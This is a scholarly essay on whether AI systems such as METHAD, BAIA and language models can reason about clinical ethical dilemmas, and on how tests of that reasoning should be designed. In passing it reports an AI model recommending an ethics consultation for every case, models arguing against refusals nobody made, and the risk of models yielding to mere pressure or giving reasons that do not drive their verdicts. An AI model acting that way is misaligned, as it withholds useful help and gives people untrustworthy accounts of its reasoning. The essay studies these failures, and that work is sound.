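Dutta Roy (2025), in *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, proposes a larger system built on language models. BAIA would collect medical facts and the stories of the patient and family, then look for a similar past case. It would then draw up a "mattering map" of what matters most to the people involved, weigh the four principles, and finally work through what might happen under each option. It could also consult other programs, including METHAD and Delphi.

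In principle, this design covers much of the work that METHAD leaves to people. Dutta Roy applies it to two real cases. In one, the family of a 68-year-old man with multiple organ failure wanted everything possible done, but his doctors thought further treatment might be futile. The other concerned 22-month-old conjoined twins, one of whom depended on her sister's circulation and was not expected to survive separation.

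Both discussions describe only what BAIA would do. For the man with organ failure, Dutta Roy says that BAIA could compare palliative care with full treatment, but doesn't say which it would recommend. For the twins, he says that it would give a recommendation that respects the family's values, but doesn't say what the recommendation would be. People would still interview the families in both cases. The examples show that someone can describe a hard case under BAIA's headings, but not that the system can resolve one or reduce the distress of doctors and nurses, as Dutta Roy hopes. He calls the work a "theoretical approach" and plans to try it on actual cases next. BAIA is a weaker demonstration than METHAD, which at least produced verdicts that others could check.

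*Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents* (Stroud and Sharp, 2026) suggests that ethicists might one day use systems like BAIA for a second opinion, and that hospitals without an ethics service might benefit most.

Some clinicians may already consult chatbots about ethical decisions. A newsletter article from November 2024, *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, makes this claim in its headline but gives no figures. Klugman worries that staff will use chatbots to get round an ethicist whose answers they dislike, since a chatbot is less likely to challenge them. When he tried Google's Gemini that year, it handled simple cases reasonably well, but its answers became less certain as he added detail, and it recommended an ethics consultation for every case.

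Another ethicist, Benjamin Krohmal, thinks chatbots can help clinicians spot ethical issues and work out what to ask. He would still call an ethicist about any particular patient, partly to protect the patient's privacy and partly because talking to everyone involved often settles the disagreement or reveals a fact that changes the question.

### What is left of the argument

Language models don't affect two premises of the argument against METHAD: that a proof of concept must show that a method can do the task its makers name, and that resolving a dilemma requires reasoning about it. Another premise, about what the makers claim, has to be checked for each system. Mitsuyama and colleagues state that they do not measure ethical correctness, so the objection doesn't apply to their work. It does apply to BAIA, which is meant to harmonise ethical perspectives and improve decisions.

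Agreement with ethicists still doesn't show reasoning. But for language models, agreement is no longer the only evidence, because people can also read and grade the reasons the models give. To apply to language models, the argument needs the further premise that good written reasons don't show reasoning either.

That premise has fair support for the models of 2024 and early 2025. Some of them argued against refusals that nobody had made, and many verdicts changed with how researchers asked the question. The premise is much less certain for later models. The newest ones in these studies date from late 2025, and companies have released others since. Those may well be better at moral reasoning, but their progress in other subjects is not enough to show it. In *MoReBench*, models' scores for moral reasoning had almost no correlation with their scores for mathematics, programming or general knowledge.

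## What would a successful demonstration have to show?

Newer language models may reason better about ethics than those of 2025, but showing this would require a better test. Some philosophers doubt that any test could show it.

### The objection that dilemmas have no answer key

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers who test programs on dilemmas misunderstand what dilemmas are for. In a famous example, which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson adapted from one by Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In a variant, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push the man, although either act would kill one person and save five. Foot was interested in abortion,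 and used trolleys because few people have strong opinions about them. Comparing such cases helps philosophers find out which differences between acts matter to people and why, but it doesn't tell them which act is right.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, conclude that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark is a set of test cases and a way of scoring a program's answers, so it needs a ground truth, the correct answers to score them against. If a program is meant to detect cats in photographs, researchers can check its answers against what the photographs show. For dilemmas, researchers often use people's opinions instead. The Moral Machine, an online game, asked people worldwide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. A car that followed the majority would do what most players prefer, but that wouldn't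 show that its choice was right. METHAD's labels are open to the same objection, because some of them record only what an ethics committee would probably decide.

There may also be no moral facts to find. Some philosophers think moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and J. L. Mackie thought they were all false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take sides, but they object that anyone who builds an ethics benchmark assumes that moral facts exist and that we can know them. They add that even if both assumptions are true, a benchmark can't cover every situation a program might encounter, and a mistake in a rare situation may do great harm.

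### How much of the objection can be answered?

A proof of concept is meant to show only that a method can do the task at all. A good score on a set of test cases would not show that the program was safe to use, because no set covers everything that might happen on a ward.

The doubt about moral facts applies to people as much as to programs, yet hospitals can still tell a good ethics consultant from a bad one by using standards that nearly everyone involved accepts. A consultant who suggested letting the man with the infected leg die to free his bed for a wealthy donor would fail by any of them. Snoswell and colleagues think that ground truth in ethics is generally out of reach, except in "extreme cases". They want researchers to expect of a program what people expect of one another: verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons, consistency across similar cases, and reasonable mistakes.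 Only 10 of the 69 studies they surveyed checked whether verdicts were reasonable in this sense.

A test of this kind measures a program against the standards of particular people. LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to talk about "values" rather than "ethics" because researchers then have to say whose values they mean. Testers can do that, and a successful test would show that a program reasons about as well as clinical ethicists from certain countries. No one has shown this yet, and it would not establish that the program is ethical.

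Reasonable people who disagree about a verdict can still judge the reasoning behind it. The scores in *MoReBench* distinguished poor, middling and good reasoning, and good arguments for opposite conclusions scored about the same. This check used only thirty scenarios, so it could have missed a slight bias towards one side, but it would probably have revealed a large one.

A vote among ethicists doesn't produce a ground truth, even if all three agree that the surgeon may amputate only if the man lacks capacity and the operation is in his interests.

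| | Does he lack capacity? | Is it in his interests? | May she amputate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethicist B | Yes | No | No |
| Ethicist C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority thinks that he lacks capacity and that the operation is in his interests, yet it votes against amputating. To match the majority's verdict, a program would have to answer "no", even though correct reasoning from the majority's other two answers leads to "yes".

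Ghose, Rasaee and colleagues, in *Doing Ethics with AI*, look for convergence instead. Their procedure collects possible policies from the public, experts and ethical theories, scores how well each agrees with the others, and selects the one with the highest total. This may be a sensible way to choose a policy. But if the public and the experts share a prejudice, the winning policy will probably share it too, so a high score doesn't show that the policy is right.

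### Choosing the cases

A program can get uncontroversial cases right by repeating what textbooks say, so a test of moral reasoning needs cases on which ethicists disagree. Testers have to measure that disagreement with a large enough panel. If 70% of ethicists would amputate in a given case and 30% would not, a panel of ten will split 10–0 or 9–1 about 15% of the time, making a disputed case look settled. With a panel of 25, a majority of at least 90% would occur less than 1% of the time.

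The test should also include some easy cases, to catch a program that argues well about hard cases but recommends something monstrous in an easy one. All the cases should be new, since a program may have learned from published discussions of old ones. *MoReBench* planned to keep half of its 1,000 scenarios private for this reason.

Each case should be a full narrative that includes irrelevant details, such as what the patient ate for breakfast or the ward's new curtains, and omits words such as "capacity" that signal the ethical issue. Otherwise the test can't identify a program that weighs considerations well only after somebody else has selected them. Snoswell and colleagues say that researchers who supply a neat summary do 99% of the work for the model.

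Recent models may be better at this than those Kilov and colleagues tested. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a later experiment by Lazar's group with 1,000 computer-generated cases. When the researchers added irrelevant details, distracting remarks or a surrounding chat, the models still picked out much the same morally relevant features. Lazar thinks this skill "basically seems solved" for short written cases, though he allows that the test may have been too easy. The test also compared each model's answers with its own answers to the plain versions, so a model that overlooked the man's remark about the weekend both times would have scored well.

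Even a cluttered story contains only the facts its writer selected. Lazar himself says that anyone who has reduced a real situation to 500 words has already done most of the work of noticing what matters. A harder and fairer test would give the system the ward's notes and transcripts of conversations there.

### Pairs of cases

LaCroix's account of what dilemmas are for suggests that a good way to test with them is to compare one case with another. The trolley cases are informative because philosophers compare them, and testers can often do the same without knowing the right verdict in either case.

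A successful demonstration would have to show that a program's advice, or its confidence in that advice, depends on the morally relevant facts of a case. In one version of the surgeon's case, the man has a fever and expects to be home by the weekend. In another, he has no fever, knows the date and says that he would rather die than lose his leg. A program that gives the same advice with the same confidence in both has probably recognised a familiar kind of story and repeated the usual answer. The advice also shouldn't change if the only difference between two versions is whether the story happens on a Monday or a Tuesday, because the day doesn't matter.

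If half the pairs in a test differed in a relevant detail and half in an irrelevant one, a program would score 50% by always changing its advice between the two versions or by never changing it. Testers should also run every version several times. According to *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, a language model can give different judgements, with different reasons, when given the same dilemma twice. Without repeated runs, testers might mistake this random variation for a response to the changed detail.

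Longer series of versions can reveal more. Lazar describes another experiment in which his group wrote seven versions of a statement, each giving a stronger reason to choose it than the last. Models chose repeatedly between one of these versions and an unrelated option. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as the reason gets stronger. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence.

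Those statements were not clinical cases, but testers could write seven versions of the surgeon's case, with the man understanding more in each one. Philosophers may disagree about at which version the surgeon should start respecting his refusal, but hardly any would defend a program that respected it in the fourth version and overrode it in the sixth.

### Testing the reasons

Ethicists should score the program's reasons without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them, since some will be impressed by a machine and others will distrust it. Human ethicists should answer the same cases, and an editor should make all the answers similar in length and layout, which Lazar notes often sway people's ratings. Scoring the reasons would catch a program that reached a defensible verdict for a bad reason, such as respecting the man's refusal because amputations are expensive.

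The scores mean little unless the people giving them agree reasonably well. In *MoReBench*, two experts judged separately whether each answer met each criterion, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two experts would have agreed half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.75 means they agreed on 87.5% of their judgements. That is good agreement, but they were only checking answers against a list, and other experts might have written a different list.

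Agreement is lower without a list. In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, about twelve members of the public compared each pair of answers on each case, and an average of 72% sided with the majority. If twelve people chose at random, the average majority would be about 61%.

A program may give excellent reasons that had no influence on its verdict. Suppose it recommends amputating and gives as its reason that the man doesn't realise he is dying. Testers can change the story so that he does realise, then present it in a fresh conversation. If the program still recommends amputating but now cites his age, its first reason was probably a rationalisation. One such result isn't conclusive, because either reason may have been enough on its own. Testers could therefore ask the program beforehand which facts would change its advice, then alter those facts and check whether the advice changes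 as predicted.

Evaluators should also add details that ought to make no difference, such as a remark that the head of surgery wants to operate, and check whether the verdict changes without the explanation mentioning the remark. None of the 69 studies in Snoswell and colleagues' survey checked whether a model's justifications were the basis of its verdicts.

### Gaps, regrets and second thoughts

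The program should recognize when it doesn't have enough information to give advice. Testers can delete what the man said about going home and see whether the program asks how well he understands his situation. Other cases should be complete, or a program that always asked for more information would pass. In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, which used published cases, four of the six models did better than the public at naming further facts that would help. But the researchers had asked for those facts, and on a ward nobody tells an adviser that something is missing.

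The program should also identify any moral remainder, meaning what is still owed to someone after a justified choice. If it recommends amputating, its output should include that the surgeon will owe the man an explanation once his fever has gone. The test should also include cases that call for no apology, to detect a program that adds one to every answer.

Cases that may have no single right verdict are harder to score, because philosophers who deny that genuine dilemmas exist won't accept any example of one. Testers could give full marks to an answer that states that neither requirement overrides the other, or one that recommends an act and acknowledges how serious a breach it involves. They would mark down an answer that settled Sophie's choice by calculation without acknowledging any breach. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that programs that sort things into categories usually can't answer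 "I don't know", so they would do poorly here however many cases they had learned from.

In the last part of the test, a tester responds to the program's verdict. In half the cases, she gives a good objection. If the program recommended amputating because the man got the year wrong, she might say that people can lose track of the date and still know what they can't bear, and that his daughter thinks the refusal is typical of him. In the other half, she only insists that she is a senior surgeon and the program is mistaken. The two replies should be equally long and equally confident. A program fails if it yields to both, because it is merely agreeable, or to neither, because it can't learn from criticism. It might reasonably become a little less sure when an expert disagrees, so testers should record how much its confidence changes as well as whether its verdict does.

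### How good is good enough, and how many cases does it take?

A program's scores need something to stand beside. Useful comparisons are with:

- the answer that is most common in the test, given every time;
- one simple rule, such as "follow the wishes of capable adults, and otherwise do what is medically best";
- members of the public;
- ethicists.

If members of the public do as well as the ethicists, either the cases don't require expertise or the scoring doesn't detect it.

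The best models scored between 60% and 70% on *MoReBench*, but Lazar objects that no people answered the same questions, so it is hard to say whether those scores are good. When he and a colleague gave models the experts' own task, writing the criteria for a good answer, scores rose as high as 89%. He concludes that reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". This is a fair challenge to reading the lower scores as failure. But listing what a good answer should contain is different from giving one, and the experiment didn't test whether a model's reasons affect its verdicts.

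Disagreement among ethicists limits how often a program can agree with them on disputed cases. If 60% of ethicists would amputate and 40% would not, a program can agree with a randomly chosen ethicist at most 60% of the time, by recommending amputation. Two randomly chosen ethicists agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). So a program that always guessed the majority view would agree with ethicists more often than they agree with each other, without reasoning about the case. For disputed cases, the scores for reasons, pairs and replies to objections are therefore more informative than agreement, which is mainly useful for clear cases.

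The test also needs enough cases. To tell a system with 75% agreement from one with 85%, the number required for each system is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 247

or about 250. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 69 cases for each system, as many as METHAD's team had, that chance would be only about 31%.

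The formula assumes that the two systems are tested on different cases. Fewer cases are needed if both systems are tested on the same ones and mostly make the same mistakes. About 110 would be enough if, in only 2% of cases, the weaker system was right and the stronger one was wrong.

Adding judges does not make up for having too few cases. Kilov and colleagues planned 2,016 comparisons for their first experiment so that they would have an 86% chance of detecting a difference if the best system beat the worst 60% of the time. But the comparisons covered only twelve cases, and a different twelve might have produced a different ranking. Lazar, who worked on the study, now says the dataset was too small.

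### The roadmap in *Nature*

In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, published "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" in *Nature*. In UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The objection to METHAD rests on much the same distinction.

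Several of the proposals match the test set out above. Haas and colleagues want new cases in which a model can't succeed by guessing what people would like to hear. They also want testers to add and remove relevant and irrelevant details in each case, and to present the same case in different wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Testers of a clinical adviser should therefore pose each case both ways.

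Haas and colleagues also stress that morality varies between cultures, and suggest that developing tests for different cultures may require a joint global effort. Panels of ethicists in two countries might reasonably differ on how much say the daughter should have in her father's treatment, and one panel could mark the other's answer wrong. Testers should therefore recruit panels from several cultures and report their scores separately. UAB Reporter mentions no requirement about moral remainder or about objections and pressure, which matter a good deal for an adviser dealing with a particular family.

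May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, although he thinks future ones might. Lazar believes the best models already have an important part of it. They may disagree less about what the models can write than about how they produce it. Researchers have hardly tested whether the considerations in a model's answer are the ones that determine its verdict.

### How existing systems score

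The table applies the requirements to METHAD, GenEth and language models. The last column, for language models, combines results from different models released since 2024, so no single model produced all of them. "Not tested" there means there is no result in *MoReBench* or in the studies by Kilov and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues, van Nuenen and Sachdeva, or Lazar's group.

| Requirement | METHAD | GenEth | Language models |
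|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on which experts measurably disagree | Not tested | A few questions about refused treatment | Tested for consistency and priorities, not for the quality of reasons |
| Full narratives | Impossible: it needs a form | Impossible: it needs scores for duties | Mixed results |
| Advice changes with relevant details | Altered cases in training, but no separate score | Not tested | Some failures in older models; later ones did better |
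| Advice ignores irrelevant details | Yes, because the form leaves them out | Yes, because the scores leave them out | Often fails when the point of view or instructions change |
| Ethicists score the reasons blind | It gives no reasons | Not tested | Experts wrote criteria, but a model did most of the marking |
| Changing the stated reason changes the verdict | It gives no reasons | Anyone can check this against the rule | Not tested |
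| Notices missing facts | Impossible | Only in training, when two cases contradict each other | Good when asked |
| Recognises moral remainder | Impossible | Impossible | Not tested |
| Recognises cases with no single verdict | Impossible: 0.5 can mean several things | It can report a tie; not tested | Often mentions both sides; not tested |
| Yields to good objections, not to pressure | Impossible | Impossible without retraining | Not tested |
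| Baselines and number of cases | None; 69 cases | Ethicists only; 28 questions | People in some studies; from 12 to 2,939 cases |

METHAD and GenEth ignore irrelevant details only because people have removed them beforehand. That is an advantage in a tool, but it isn't evidence of judgement. Language models can at least attempt everything in the table. Their weakest point is the link between the reasons they give and their verdicts. In GenEth, anyone can see that link by reading the rule.

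### Is the standard too high?

It may seem unfair to require a program to pass this test when many people would fail it. Surgeons get tired, committee members defer to whoever speaks first, and the philosophers in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment did no better than the public.

Lazar responds to this objection as it applies to coherence, arguing that institutions and other people hold us to account when we are inconsistent, and that human limits shouldn't restrict our ambitions for AI. The point about accountability has some force, since a surgeon who overrides a refusal may have to explain herself to her colleagues, the daughter and perhaps a court. But a hospital could impose similar checks on a program, so accountability alone doesn't justify a stricter test for the program.

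The standard depends on what the program's makers claim. If they claim that it predicts what ethics committees will recommend, they need to test it on new cases, compare it with sensible baselines and use a large enough sample, but most of the other requirements in the table don't apply. If they claim that it helps doctors make better decisions, they need a trial that compares doctors who use it with doctors who don't. Only a team that claims its program resolves ethical dilemmas by reasoning about them has to meet the remaining requirements. Similarly, hospitals don't test every surgeon on moral philosophy, but they wouldn't hire an ethics consultant who couldn't explain his advice or who abandoned it whenever someone pressured him.

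Ethicists should take the test alongside the program, partly to keep the test fair. If most of them changed their verdicts when the same facts came in a different order, testers would have to relax the requirement that verdicts stay the same or accept that the ethicists had failed it too. If a program did as well as the ethicists on every part of the test, critics would need another reason to say that only the ethicists had reasoned about the conflict.
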